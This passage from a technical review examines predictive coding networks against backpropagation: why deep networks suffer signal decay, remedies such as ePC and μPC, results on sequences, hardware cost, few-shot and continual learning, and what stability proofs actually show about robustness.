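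With five layers, the best version of predictive coding performed about as well as backpropagation. Its small leads are not good evidence of an advantage, because taking the best of six predictive coding methods and the best of only two backpropagation methods slightly favours predictive coding. With more layers, predictive coding got worse, while backpropagation improved on CIFAR-10 with each increase in depth. Pinchetti and colleagues describe the two as comparable up to about seven layers, which is fair for CIFAR-10, but on Tiny ImageNet the seven-layer predictive coding network was already five points behind.

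The most accurate predictive coding methods on the harder tasks mostly used nudging. Standard predictive coding clamps the output to the target, whereas nudging moves it only part of the way. The idea comes from equilibrium propagation, another local learning rule, which compares a network's settled state with and without a nudge towards the target. Negative nudging moves the output away from the target and reverses the sign of the weight updates. Centred nudging, which was usually the best of all, alternates at random between epochs of positive and negative nudging. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

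The network with one hidden unit suggests why this works. Its output starts at 1 and its target is 2. A nudge of one-tenth fixes the output at 1.1, so the hidden unit settles at 1.05. The second weight then changes 1.05 times as much as the first, compared with 1.5 times under full clamping. With a negative nudge of the same size, the ratio is 0.95. Averaged over the two nudges, both weights change equally, as in backpropagation. The benchmark's networks are far larger, and the team often strengthened the nudge during training, so the match there is only approximate. Still, the predictive coding variant that came closest to backpropagation's accuracy tends to reproduce backpropagation's updates, so it is unlikely to differ much in robustness.

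PCNs did relatively better at reconstructing images. On CIFAR-10, the mean squared error was 0.0067 for standard predictive coding, 0.0055 for the incremental version and 0.0062 for an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it) trained with backpropagation. The PCNs needed only the rebuilding half, with three layers instead of six, because the inference phase finds the compressed image. These networks were also shallow, so the comparison did not test the problem with depth.

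### Why depth was an obstacle

The inference phase has to carry the output error back to the earlier layers. In a three-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST with a settling step size of 0.01, Pinchetti and colleagues found that the energy in the first hidden layer was about a million times smaller than in the last layer. A step size of 1 evened out the energies but greatly reduced accuracy.

Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2026), in *ePC*, traced this imbalance to the settling process. In the first step, the last hidden layer moves by the step size γ times the signal from the output. This creates an error that moves the layer before it in the next step, scaled by γ again. The first signal to reach a layer k layers back from the output has therefore been multiplied by γ^k, ignoring the effect of the weights. With a step size of 0.1, a signal is a hundred million times weaker after eight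 layers. Standard 32-bit arithmetic carries only about eight digits, so adding such a small number to an activity may not change it at all, in which case the signal goes no further.

Further steps bring more of the signal through. Under the simplifying assumptions that the predictions stay fixed and the weights neither amplify nor shrink the signal, the error k layers from the output after t steps is proportional to

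(t choose k) × γ^k × (1 − γ)^(t−k),

where "t choose k" is the number of ways to pick the k steps at which the signal moves back a layer. For a layer eight back from the output and a step size of 0.1, this gives about 0.0000004 of the original signal after 10 steps, and 0.15 after 80. In the PCX benchmark, the nine-layer networks had between 9 and 18 steps. Momentum in the inference phase raised accuracy substantially there, but it did not close the gap.

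If training cuts the settling phase short, the lower layers barely learn and stay close to their random starting weights. This is easy to miss because the activities may appear to have converged. Goemaere and colleagues also suggest that only images that are mislabeled or that the network finds very hard produce errors large enough to reach the lower layers, so different layers effectively learn from different data. They suggest that some of predictive coding's reported advantages in online and continual learning may have been side effects of this poor transmission of errors. The same doubt would apply to a robustness result from a deep PCN unless the experimenters had checked that all its layers had trained.

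Innocenti identifies two more difficulties that are partly independent of the step size. In a standard PCN, activities in the forward pass tend to vanish or explode with depth. If each of 100 layers multiplies a signal by 0.9, the signal shrinks to about 0.003% of its original size, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows about 14,000-fold.

The energy also becomes ill-conditioned, meaning that it curves far more sharply in some directions than in others. For example, in a chain of single units with all weights equal to 1, the curvature in the sharpest direction is about 48 times that in the flattest with 10 hidden units, and about 4,100 times with 100. A step small enough to be stable in the sharpest direction makes almost no progress in the flattest. In Innocenti's analysis, the problem gets worse with width, training time and especially depth.

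### Training deeper networks

Innocenti's remedy, μPC, builds on the maximal update parameterisation, a set of scaling rules that keeps activities and weight updates at a similar size as a network grows. With μPC, networks of more than 100 layers trained stably with little tuning and reached competitive accuracy on simple classification tasks. Innocenti knows of no earlier network this deep that was trained with a local or brain-inspired learning algorithm.

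Simple classification doesn't need 100 layers, so this result is evidence about stability more than about what PCNs can learn. Goemaere and colleagues say that μPC applies only to networks with skip connections, and they still found signal decay in it. Innocenti proves that μPC converges to backpropagation in a certain limit, which agrees with the earlier result for wide networks.

Goemaere and colleagues took a different approach, which works for plain networks as well. Their method, error-based predictive coding (ePC), minimises the same energy but treats the errors as the variables to adjust, instead of the activities. Each layer's activity is its prediction plus its error, so the output depends directly on the input and every error in the network. The errors start at zero. At each step, a forward pass computes the output, and automatic differentiation, the same software routine that backpropagation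 uses, works out how each error affects the loss. Every error then changes at once, at a rate set by the step size:

Δe_l = −γ ( e_l + ∂loss/∂e_l ).

The signal crosses the whole network before it is multiplied by the step size γ, so it shrinks by a factor of γ once instead of once per layer.

Suppose a chain has two hidden units, all weights equal to 1, an input of 1 and a target of 2. With a step size of 0.25, the first step of standard predictive coding raises the second hidden unit by 0.25 and leaves the first unchanged. On the next step, the first unit rises by only 0.0625. In ePC, the errors at both hidden units rise by 0.25 on the first step. Both methods end with an error of ⅓ at every layer and the same weight updates.

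On a 20-layer linear network trained on MNIST, ePC converged more than 100 times faster than standard predictive coding. On deep nonlinear networks, standard predictive coding needed more than 100,000 steps. The next table gives accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-100 with a squared-error loss.

| Network | Standard predictive coding | ePC | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 | 50.4 | 64.4 | 64.8 |
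| VGG-7 | 42.9 | 66.6 | 66.2 |
| VGG-9 | 45.7 | 61.4 | 66.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 22.8 | 68.5 | 69.9 |

The ResNet-18 figure for standard predictive coding comes from the PCX benchmark, because the network was unstable when Goemaere and colleagues tried to train it that way. On CIFAR-10, ePC brought ResNet-18 to 92.2%, against 92.4% for backpropagation. But VGG-9 fell five points short of backpropagation on CIFAR-100, and VGG-7 fell more than six points short with a cross-entropy loss, which scores the probability given to the right class. Still, accuracy no longer collapses as networks get deeper, which is strong evidence that signal decay caused most of the collapse.

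ePC gives up locality to achieve this. Each weight update is still local once the activities have settled, but the settling depends on gradients that pass through the whole network. Goemaere and colleagues offer ePC as a tool for simulating predictive coding on digital computers, not as a model of the brain.

They also report that their tuning consistently led to settings in which the method approximates backpropagation. This can happen because, after a single step from zero, each error equals the step size times the error term that backpropagation would compute. Good accuracy therefore does not show that prospective configuration, the feature that makes predictive coding different, scales to deep networks. A network that settles fully, differs clearly from backpropagation and still classifies well would be more informative about robustness, but the tuned results do not include one.

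Another way to speed up settling is to start from better initial values. Pinchetti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization*, first compared existing initialization methods on a five-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST. Starting from a forward pass worked best when there were few settling steps. Starting from random values, zeros or values left over from the previous batch gave similar accuracy with 100 steps.

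Their new method sorts each batch of training images by class and records the settled activities. In the next batch, the hidden layers for a horse image, for example, start from the average settled activities for previous horse images. The hidden layers then start with some information about the label, so the error doesn't have to travel all the way back from the output. The best results came from initializing roughly the first half of the layers with a forward pass and the rest with class averages. Because the method needs the label, it can be used only during training.

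With AlexNet, an older convolutional network, the new starting values raised predictive coding's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.7% to 75.4%, compared with 75.8% for backpropagation. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), the new method beat backpropagation by 0.2 to 1 percentage points, and its lead generally grew with less training data. These networks are modest and 75% is a low score for CIFAR-10, so the result is better evidence that the method speeds up settling than that it solves predictive coding's problems with deep networks.

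### Sequences and language

A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, has a similar problem across time steps instead of layers. A weight may affect the answer through an activity it helped produce hundreds of steps earlier. The usual solution, backpropagation through time, stores the network's activities for the whole sequence and passes errors backwards through them. *Learning Long-Range Dependencies with Temporal Predictive Coding* (Potter and Rhodes, 2026) shows that the standard version of predictive coding for sequences treats the previous activity as fixed, so it credits recurrent weights only for their effect at the current step.

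Potter and Rhodes combined predictive coding with real-time recurrent learning, an older method that keeps a running record of how each recurrent weight has influenced each hidden activity so far. Predictive coding supplies the error at the current step, and the record converts that error into a weight update that also accounts for earlier steps. In a fully connected layer with 1,000 hidden units and a million recurrent weights, the record has a billion entries. Potter and Rhodes removed most of them by using a recurrent layer in which each unit depends only on its own previous value.

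The combined method performed almost identically to backpropagation through time:

| Task | Measure | Predictive coding | Backpropagation through time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text from WikiText-103 | Bits per character (lower is better) | 1.865 | 1.864 |
| Translation between English and French | BLEU, overlap with reference translations (higher is better) | 20.23 | 20.29 |
| Predicting a small drone's movements | Mean position error in metres (lower is better) | 0.506 | 0.505 |

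WikiText-103 contains roughly 100 million words of Wikipedia articles, which makes it much larger than the datasets in the image benchmarks. However, the network has little depth. At each step, settling only has to cross the recurrent layer and a short readout, while the record carries credit through time. The experiment therefore largely avoids the problem that held back ResNet-18. It also used recurrent networks, so it does not show that predictive coding could train a transformer, the design behind most large language models.

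Potter and Rhodes prove that their method computes exactly the gradients of backpropagation through time under three conditions: the settling converges, the predictions stay fixed during settling, and the network carries its predicted activities, not the settled ones, forward to the next step. Their experiments kept only the third condition, yet the scores were nearly the same as those of backpropagation through time. The scores give no sign that the two methods learned different things, though they don't prove that the weights are similar.

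Settling was also useful after training in the drone task. When the network received occasional measurements of the drone's true state, it could settle to values consistent with them, and its final position error fell from 0.805 to 0.402 metres. A classifier under attack has only the altered image, with no additional accurate information to correct it, so the experiment doesn't show how settling would respond to an adversary.

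### Predictive Brain Networks

Predictive Brain Networks, the most recent system to combine predictive coding with modern deep learning, use a looser kind of local training. *Local learning is all you need* (Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig, 2026) builds them as a stack of recurrent autoencoders that learn from unlabelled video. At each level, an encoder compresses the signal from the level below, and a decoder uses the result to predict what will come next. Each level's loss falls as its predictions become more like the true next input and less like other, mismatched inputs.

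In the main version, gradients stop at the boundary between levels, so each level learns only from its own prediction loss. Within a level, gradients still pass back through the decoder to reach the encoder. Training is therefore local to a block of the network, whereas in a standard PCN it would be local to a single connection. The main version also has no inference phase that minimises a shared energy before each weight update. Gütlin and colleagues acknowledge that the method also departs from biology because the network needs access to inputs from other times while it learns, in order to compare a prediction with them.

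They compared the networks' activity with brain scans of people looking at 515 natural images. Across seven visual areas, the main version matched the brain data significantly better than ResNet-50 or ConvNeXt, two standard image classifiers, in 7 of 14 comparisons, and never significantly worse. Versions of the same architecture trained with gradients flowing between levels also did well. The standard classifiers did best overall at recognising human actions in video clips. PredNet, an earlier network inspired by predictive coding, was further behind them than the main version was.

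Two versions followed Rao and Ballard's scheme more closely by subtracting the prediction from the incoming signal. They matched higher visual areas poorly and generally performed worse. Much of the success of Predictive Brain Networks therefore comes from parts that classical predictive coding lacks.

Gütlin and colleagues report no tests with adversarial examples, and a close match to brain responses can't stand in for them.

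### Speed on ordinary hardware

PCX is faster than earlier predictive coding software, but predictive coding still takes longer than backpropagation on a graphics processor. Pinchetti and colleagues timed one epoch of training for several combinations of network and dataset:

| Network and dataset | Backpropagation | Predictive coding in PCX | Predictive coding in an earlier library |
|---|---|---|---|
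| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 1.8 s | 1.9 s | 5.9 s |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.0 s | 3.9 s | 17.9 s |
| VGG-5, CIFAR-100 | 1.6 s | 5.3 s | 13.5 s |
| VGG-7, Tiny ImageNet | 7.6 s | 54.6 s | 137.6 s |

The smallest network trained almost as fast as with backpropagation, but VGG-7 took about seven times as long. Training time also grew in proportion to the number of layers. The layers could in principle settle at the same time, but the software could only run them in parallel when they were all the same size, which is rare in useful networks.

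Advocates often cite this potential for parallel settling as an advantage over backpropagation. *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation*, a 2023 evaluation, challenged the claim, and Goemaere and colleagues repeat its argument. A local signal can move only one layer per step, so after a forward pass, a network with L layers needs at least L sequential steps before the output error can affect the first layer, however many processors are available.

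Matrix multiplications take up most of the computing time, so counting them makes the comparison more exact. With perfect parallelism, each settling step needs two matrix multiplications in sequence, so T steps need 2T. Backpropagation needs 2L − 1 for a complete update of a network with L layers. For five layers, backpropagation needs 9 and predictive coding needs at least 10, plus 5 for the initial forward pass. Even in this ideal case, updating the layers in parallel only brings predictive coding roughly level with backpropagation. Signal decay makes the number of steps needed in practice much larger.

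Starting the hidden layers at class-average values is one way around the minimum of L steps, because they no longer have to wait for the label's first signal. Pinchetti and colleagues trained five-layer networks with as few as three steps, and report up to five times fewer sequential multiplications than standard predictive coding. This is a count of operations, not a measurement of elapsed time, and it assumes that all layers run in parallel, which they say current hardware and software do not do efficiently.

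ePC doesn't escape the cost either. One of its steps takes only 5–20% longer than a step of standard predictive coding, and it needs far fewer of them. But every step includes a forward pass and a backward pass through the whole network, which is already about the work of a full backpropagation update. On a digital computer, ePC can approach backpropagation's speed but can't beat it.

### Neuromorphic and physical hardware

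Proponents usually reply that graphics processors are poorly suited to predictive coding. Neuromorphic chips, which are inspired by the brain, spread memory and computation over many small cores that communicate mainly with their neighbours. Potter and Rhodes argue that backpropagation fits these chips badly because it needs a separate backward pass, whereas predictive coding uses the same local process to compute activities and distribute errors. This could matter for drones or wearable sensors that must keep learning on very little power.

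However, backpropagation can run on this kind of hardware. Potter and Rhodes describe a system that runs it entirely on Loihi, Intel's neuromorphic processor. The system needs an additional pathway for errors, extra groups of units to preserve activities, and a circuit to coordinate the stages. The case for predictive coding thus depends on how much overhead these additions create, and a fair test would compare the energy each method uses to reach the same accuracy on the same chip.

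An analog machine might offer a bigger advantage. If a physical circuit's own energy had the same form as a PCN's, the circuit would settle by itself, nearly instantly and with little power. The signal decay that Goemaere and colleagues describe comes from simulating the process in separate steps, so they expect a physical system to avoid it. No such hardware exists yet for predictive coding. Innocenti thinks it quite possible that local learning algorithms will only become practical at scale on analog or neuromorphic machines.

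The best digital results so far come from settings that stay close to backpropagation, whereas a physical circuit would settle all the way to equilibrium. These results are therefore limited evidence of how such a circuit would perform. Goemaere and colleagues name the poor understanding of predictive coding at equilibrium as a main obstacle to building the hardware. More efficient training would not by itself make a classifier harder to attack, but it could make adversarial training more practical.

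### The largest tasks so far

Among these comparisons, the largest task on which predictive coding has matched backpropagation is predicting text from WikiText-103, where it was combined with real-time recurrent learning. In image classification, the largest is Tiny ImageNet, where a five-layer predictive coding network trained with nudging scored 46.4%, compared with 44.9% for backpropagation. ePC has the strongest result for a deeper standard network, 92.2% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, but it relies on non-local settling. Innocenti still considers training very deep networks on datasets the size of ImageNet (more than a million photographs) an open challenge for predictive coding and other local learning rules.

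## Experiments on learning from few examples

Advocates of predictive coding make two claims about learning from little data, and "few-shot" can refer to either. In machine learning, the term usually means that a network first trains on many classes and must then recognise new ones from one to five labelled examples each. It is also used more loosely for training a network from random weights on a small dataset. A learning rule could help with one task and not the other, because the first depends mainly on whether the features learned earlier also suit the new classes, and the second on how much the network learns from each example.

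The literature doesn't always distinguish few-shot learning from training from scratch on a small dataset. In *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks*, Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022) list few-shot learning among the tasks on which PCNs outperform backpropagation. They cite *Inferring Neural Activity Before Plasticity*, in which Song, Millidge and colleagues trained networks from scratch with fewer images per class. That experiment supports only the looser claim that predictive coding learns better than backpropagation from small datasets.

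### Recognising new characters

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-inspired Predictive Coding Improves the Performance of Machine Challenging Tasks*, tested standard few-shot learning. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters, and gave the network one or five examples of each of 5, 10, 20 or 30 characters. The network then had to classify a new image as one of those characters.

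Both learning rules trained the same kind of model, a prototypical network with four convolutional blocks. It converts each image into a list of numbers and averages the lists for the examples of each character. It then assigns a new image to the character whose average is nearest to the new image's list. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over five random seeds.

| Characters to choose from | Examples of each | Backpropagation | Predictive coding |
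|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 98.41 | 98.46 |
| 5 | 5 | 99.56 | 99.59 |
| 10 | 1 | 96.87 | 96.98 |
| 10 | 5 | 99.18 | 99.19 |
| 20 | 1 | 94.64 | 94.88 |
| 20 | 5 | 98.54 | 98.59 |
| 30 | 1 | 92.97 | 93.14 |
| 30 | 5 | 97.98 | 98.05 |

Predictive coding was ahead in all eight tests, but its largest lead was 0.24 percentage points, or about one more correct answer in 400. Lee and colleagues give no measure of how much the results varied between seeds, so the differences could be due to chance. They took the backpropagation settings from the original work on prototypical networks and report no separate search for better settings for this comparison. A modest search could put backpropagation ahead because the gap is so small.

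The test also provides little evidence about how efficiently either rule learns from one or five examples. A prototypical network doesn't change its weights when it is given new characters; it only computes new averages. The learning rule acts during the earlier training, when data are plentiful.

A more basic problem is that Lee and colleagues used the fixed prediction assumption, under which, as they acknowledge, a settled PCN computes the same weight updates as backpropagation. The Omniglot experiment therefore does not test prospective configuration, in which the activities settle towards values that fit the target before the weights change. Any real difference from backpropagation must come from something else, such as stopping the settling too early or using different training settings. *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (2020), the source of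 the scheme, found its accuracy largely indistinguishable from backpropagation's on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets, though it required roughly 100 times as much computation.

### Rare classes and successive tasks

The same study includes an experiment closer to the looser claim. Lee and colleagues trained networks from scratch on versions of MNIST in which some digits were much rarer than others. At an imbalance ratio of 200, for example, a dataset with 5,000 images of the most common digit would have 25 of the rarest. The networks had three layers, with 800 hidden units.

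The experiments compared the learning rules under six loss functions, including ordinary cross-entropy and Balanced Meta-Softmax, which corrects the scores for how common each class is. The table shows percentage accuracy under these two losses.

| Imbalance ratio | Cross-entropy: backpropagation | Cross-entropy: predictive coding | Balanced: backpropagation | Balanced: predictive coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
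| 200 | 68.78 | 73.23 | 72.25 | 74.22 |
| 100 | 78.06 | 79.26 | 81.34 | 82.28 |
| 50 | 89.63 | 90.10 | 92.50 | 93.50 |
| 10 | 97.17 | 97.37 | 97.23 | 97.45 |

At a ratio of 200, switching from backpropagation to predictive coding raised accuracy by 4.45 points, more than the 3.47 points gained by switching to the balanced loss. At ratios of 100 and 50, switching the loss helped far more than switching the learning rule. Across all six losses and four ratios, predictive coding was more accurate than backpropagation in 23 of 24 comparisons, mostly by less than a point.

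That pattern is harder to attribute to chance than the Omniglot results. The baseline was also better tuned here, since Lee and colleagues searched learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.5 for backpropagation and used a single rate of 0.002 for predictive coding. However, they mention weight decay, which discourages large weights, only for predictive coding, and it can matter a good deal when a class has few examples. The two rules should compute the same updates under fixed predictions, so a difference in settings like this one could plausibly explain the gap.

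Lee and colleagues also trained networks on several tasks in succession, then tested each network on all the tasks. These experiments concern forgetting rather than scarce data, as each class had thousands of training images. The next table compares the average accuracy, in per cent, of plain gradient descent under each rule with that of Learning without Forgetting, an established method that trains on the new task while discouraging changes to the network's outputs for the old ones.

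| Tasks | Backpropagation | Predictive coding | Learning without Forgetting, with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two tasks of five classes | 93.59 | 95.85 | 99.13 |
| Fashion-MNIST, two tasks of five classes | 82.42 | 86.40 | 94.30 |
| MNIST, five tasks of two classes | 92.47 | 98.80 | 99.68 |
| CIFAR-10, five tasks of two classes | 77.51 | 80.71 | 82.86 |

Predictive coding beat plain backpropagation on all four, but Learning without Forgetting beat both. Predictive coding can also be combined with methods designed to reduce forgetting. On the first row's tasks, elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, scored 95.64% with backpropagation and 97.52% with predictive coding.

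On CIFAR-10, predictive coding's gain came from the three middle tasks. It retained the first task less well than backpropagation, scoring 70.42% against 72.17%. Lee and colleagues call the problem class-incremental, which usually means that the network must choose among all the classes seen so far. In that setting, a network trained with plain backpropagation normally forgets the earlier classes almost completely. Scores this high therefore suggest that the networks only had to choose between the classes within each task, which is much easier.

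The learning rate is a particular concern because a network that changes its weights less also forgets less. The main comparison used a rate of 0.05 for backpropagation and 0.1 for predictive coding, with no search reported. In a follow-up on the five MNIST tasks, lowering backpropagation's rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced forgetting but also hurt overall performance, while predictive coding did well at the rates tried. A poor choice of learning rate is therefore less likely to fully explain the difference on MNIST.

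In October 2026, Gütlin and colleagues cited Lee and colleagues for the idea that predictive coding may resist forgetting, but said that this still needs systematic investigation. *The Art of Not Forgetting A Local Learning Architecture for Continual Learning* (2026) describes a system that predicts text byte by byte, includes a predictive coding module, and learns through local updates. Its designers found that local updates alone could still make new knowledge interfere with old, and added a separate mechanism to regulate the size of the weight changes.

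### Training from scratch with less data

Song and colleagues provide better evidence about prospective configuration because they let the activities settle without freezing the predictions. Their networks ran for up to 128 settling steps and usually stopped after about 60. Most experiments used Fashion-MNIST and a small four-layer network with 32 units in each hidden layer. Training normally lasted 64 epochs with batches of 32 images, and they chose the best learning rate separately for each learning rule in each experiment.

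The experiments measured both the average test error over all epochs, which shows how fast a network learns, and the lowest test error, which shows the best it can do. Both learning rules had the same chance to benefit from picking the best epoch, but the lowest error is still a best-case figure, because in practice nobody can use the test images to decide when to stop training.

Song and colleagues varied the number of training images per class and found that predictive coding reached a lower error than backpropagation when there were fewer images. They also trained networks of up to 15 layers, with 64 units in each hidden layer, on only 60 images per class, or 600 of the usual 60,000. The error fell faster under predictive coding, and its advantage grew with depth. Sixty images per class is still far more than the one to five used in a standard few-shot test.

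Backpropagation depends heavily on larger batches, which average out erratic weight changes from individual images. Predictive coding depended on them less and learned faster than backpropagation with small batches. It also reached a lower minimum error in online learning, where the weights change after every image.

In the continual learning experiment, a network alternated between two tasks of five clothing classes each, using the same five outputs for both. It switched tasks every four weight updates, for 84 updates in total. At the default batch size, four updates cover 128 images, so this tested rapid switching, whereas Lee and colleagues trained on each task for much longer. Networks trained with predictive coding forgot less of the other task and relearned the current one better than those trained with backpropagation.

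Song and colleagues describe the difference as particularly large when the targets changed. They started with a network already trained with backpropagation and trained it for another 3,000 epochs. Every 64 epochs, they shuffled the meanings of five of the ten outputs, so the output for trousers might then stand for dresses. A network does well if it can relearn the shuffled outputs without disturbing the other five.

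Song and colleagues deliberately chose small networks because, they say, the large fully connected networks with the best results on Fashion-MNIST exceed 95% accuracy whichever rule trains them, which leaves no room for a meaningful comparison. Using small networks is a reasonable way to make a difference visible, but the advantage may disappear in larger ones.

### How predictive coding reduces interference

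Song and colleagues attribute these results to less interference. In their example of a bear that smells salmon but doesn't hear the river, correcting the expected sound disturbs the expected smell much less under predictive coding than under backpropagation.

Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, derive the reason for linear networks. Let r be the output error, meaning the target minus the prediction. For a small weight update on one example, the output changes in proportion to

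- Σ M_l r (x̂_{l−1} · x̂_{l−1}) under backpropagation
- Σ M_l S⁻¹ r (x*_{l−1} · x̂_{l−1}) under predictive coding

Here x̂ stands for the forward-pass activities and x* for the settled ones, and each sum runs over the layers of weights. The matrix M_l describes how a correction in layer l spreads across the outputs. It equals the product of all later weight matrices times the transpose of that product. For the last layer, M_l is the identity matrix, which leaves the error unchanged. S is the sum of the M_l.

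In the bear's network, one hidden unit feeds both outputs with weights of 1, so any change in the hidden unit changes both outputs equally, and M_1 is a two-by-two matrix of ones. The output error is (−1, 0), with the sound listed first. Under backpropagation, the first weight contributes (−1, −1) to the change in the outputs and the later weights contribute (−1, 0), for a total of (−2, −1).

Predictive coding first multiplies the error by S⁻¹, which gives (−⅔, ⅓). The first weight then contributes (−⅓, −⅓) and the later weights contribute (−4/9, 2/9), for a total of (−7/9, −1/9). The later weights cancel only part of the damage to the smell because the hidden unit has settled at ⅔ instead of 1, which makes their update smaller.

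Raising the learning rate of the later weights by half corrects for this. Their contribution becomes (−⅔, ⅓), and the total is exactly (−1, 0), with no change in the smell. Oliviers and colleagues prove that suitable learning rates for each layer can make the same correction in any linear PCN trained on one example. In this network, adjusting backpropagation's learning rates can keep the smell unchanged only by stopping training of the first weight.

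The explanation fits the experiment with shuffled outputs well, but applies less directly to few-shot learning and forgetting. It concerns several outputs for the same input, whereas forgetting happens when training on one image changes the answer for another. Oliviers and colleagues state that standard predictive coding has no mechanism to reduce interference between examples in a batch. They remove this interference by multiplying each update by a matrix computed from the whole batch, but the resulting learning rule is not local, and the proof requires a batch no larger than the narrowest layer.

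Low interference does not guarantee good learning, either. A network without hidden layers always moves its outputs straight towards the target, and so would a deep network that trained only its last layer. In the team's simulations of a toy network like the one in the bear example, fewer settling steps sometimes produced less interference only because most of the learning took place in the last layer.

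### Conditions for the advantage

Predictive coding keeps its advantage when the learning rate is tuned equally for both rules, at least in small networks. Oliviers and colleagues trained linear networks with 20 units per layer to learn a random linear mapping, trying 100 learning rates for each rule. Predictive coding learned from fewer examples with one hidden layer. With eight, it did best when the initial weights kept the overall size of the activities steady from layer to layer. Predictive coding also reached a low error sooner in a nonlinear autoencoder with three hidden layers trained on MNIST. They report similar results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another set of colour photographs, but these tests also involved reconstructing images rather than classifying them.

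The evidence on larger batches is mixed. Millidge and colleagues say that predictive coding seems to learn faster only with small batches or large learning rates. In their own test on MNIST, predictive coding and backpropagation learned at a similar rate and reached equivalent accuracy. Oliviers and colleagues found that interference increased with batch size under both rules, yet predictive coding still learned faster in several of their experiments with batches of 64. If the benefit shrinks with batch size, it would matter most to an animal or device that has to learn from one event at a time, and least for large-batch training on a graphics processor.

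*Understanding and Improving Optimization in Predictive Coding Networks* (Alonso, Krichmar and Neftci, 2023) reports that predictive coding may reach poor solutions without an adaptive optimiser. Adam, the most common of these optimisers, uses a running record of past gradients to set a separate step size for each weight. The paper also says it is unclear why predictive coding learns faster and how reliably it does so.

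Backpropagation might also benefit from Adam. Part of predictive coding's advantage comes from correcting for weights that amplify some directions much more than others, and Adam can partly compensate for differences of scale. Oliviers and colleagues compared the learning rules using plain gradient descent. Repeating the comparison on small datasets with a well-tuned adaptive optimiser for backpropagation would show how much of the advantage remains.

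Song and colleagues did use Adam for both rules in one larger test, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 200 images. They tried seven learning rates for each rule, and predictive coding reached a lower error. However, they updated the PCN's weights at each of 16 settling steps, so they also updated the backpropagation network 16 times on each batch to keep the number of updates equal. People don't normally train with backpropagation this way, and repeated updates on the same 200 images could have worsened its results. In the PCX benchmark, where backpropagation was trained normally and tuned separately, predictive coding was not clearly better on CIFAR-10.

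According to the theory, depth should favour predictive coding because backpropagation's interference grows as layers are added. Song and colleagues found this pattern in networks of up to 15 layers, but it depends on the starting weights. When Oliviers and colleagues used PyTorch's default initialisation, activities shrank from layer to layer and predictive coding's own interference increased markedly with depth. They also calculated the settled activities of their linear networks exactly, which avoided the signal decay that makes deep PCNs hard to train in practice.

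Greater width, by contrast, reduces the predicted benefit. The theory predicts the largest benefit in narrow networks, especially those with a hidden layer smaller than the output, while very wide PCNs can come close to backpropagation's updates. Lee and colleagues could not extend their experiments to VGG or ResNet networks because training took too long.

### The missing few-shot comparison

Lee and colleagues' Omniglot study appears to be the only test of a PCN on a standard few-shot benchmark, though a less prominent one may exist. Oliviers and colleagues' 2026 study, the most detailed on how efficiently PCNs use examples, does not include such a test. Omniglot leaves little room for improvement, since backpropagation scored at least 97.98% in every test with five examples. A harder benchmark such as miniImageNet, which uses colour photographs, would show differences between the methods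 more clearly.

On theoretical grounds, Oliviers and colleagues expect predictive coding to help most in networks that are already trained, because training tends to make the weights amplify some directions more than others. *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* already uses predictive coding to adapt a network trained with backpropagation to a new kind of input. A direct few-shot test would train one network on many classes with backpropagation, then adjust some copies with backpropagation and others with predictive coding, using one or five examples of each new class. The natural baseline is a prototypical network, which adds new classes without changing any weights.

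## What the theory of stability proves about robustness

Advocates of predictive coding also have a mathematical argument for robustness. In *Tight Stability, Convergence, and Robustness Bounds for Predictive Coding Networks*, Mali, Salvatori and Ororbia (2024) set out to prove that PCNs are more stable than networks trained with backpropagation, and conclude that PCNs are robust to perturbations of their sensory inputs, weights and initial activities. A proof that covered sensory inputs would be the best theoretical reason to expect a PCN to resist adversarial examples.

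### Lyapunov stability and the energy

A resting state is Lyapunov stable if a small enough push never takes the system far from it. If the system also returns to the resting state, it is asymptotically stable. A marble at the bottom of a bowl of syrup is asymptotically stable, but a marble in syrup on a flat table is only Lyapunov stable, because it stays wherever the push leaves it.

Lyapunov's method makes it possible to prove stability without solving the equations of motion. It requires a quantity that is zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system moves. For the marble in the bowl, height above the bottom will do. For a PCN, Mali and colleagues use the energy F, which they divide in the same way as Millidge and colleagues:

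F = output loss + residual energy.

The output loss is the squared error at the last layer, and the residual energy is the sum of the squared errors at the hidden layers. In the network with one hidden unit, settling lowers the output loss from 0.5 to 0.125 and raises the residual energy from 0 to 0.125.

Mali and colleagues treat training as a continuous process in which the weights W follow the negative gradient of the energy F. F then changes at a rate of −‖∇F‖², so it never increases, and it meets Lyapunov's conditions as long as it is zero at the trained weights W\* and positive elsewhere. With the weights fixed, the same argument shows that the activities converge during inference.

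Their robustness theorem concerns weights that start a small distance ΔW from W\*. It states that

‖W(t) − W\*‖ ≤ C e^(−λt) ‖ΔW‖ + a remainder,

where C and λ are positive constants and t is time. Apart from the remainder, the distance shrinks exponentially. Another theorem states that PCNs reach their resting point in fewer weight updates than networks trained with backpropagation. Mali and colleagues credit the residual energy for this, saying that it smooths the path and corrects deviations.

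### Moving the weights and moving the image

In the robustness theorem, t is training time. The weights return to W\* because training continues with images and correct targets still clamped. An adversarial example changes the image but leaves the weights at W\*, so ΔW is zero and the theorem holds trivially, however the classifier labels the image.

The result about the inference phase concerns activities that respond to the image, but it doesn't show that they resist changes to the image. Mali and colleagues note that x in their theorems stands for the network's internal activities, not its input features. Suppose the one-unit network has weights of 1, an input of 1 and a free output. If something pushes the hidden unit up to 1.3, it settles back to 1. If an attacker raises the input to 1.3, the equilibrium itself moves, so the hidden unit and the output both settle at 1.3.

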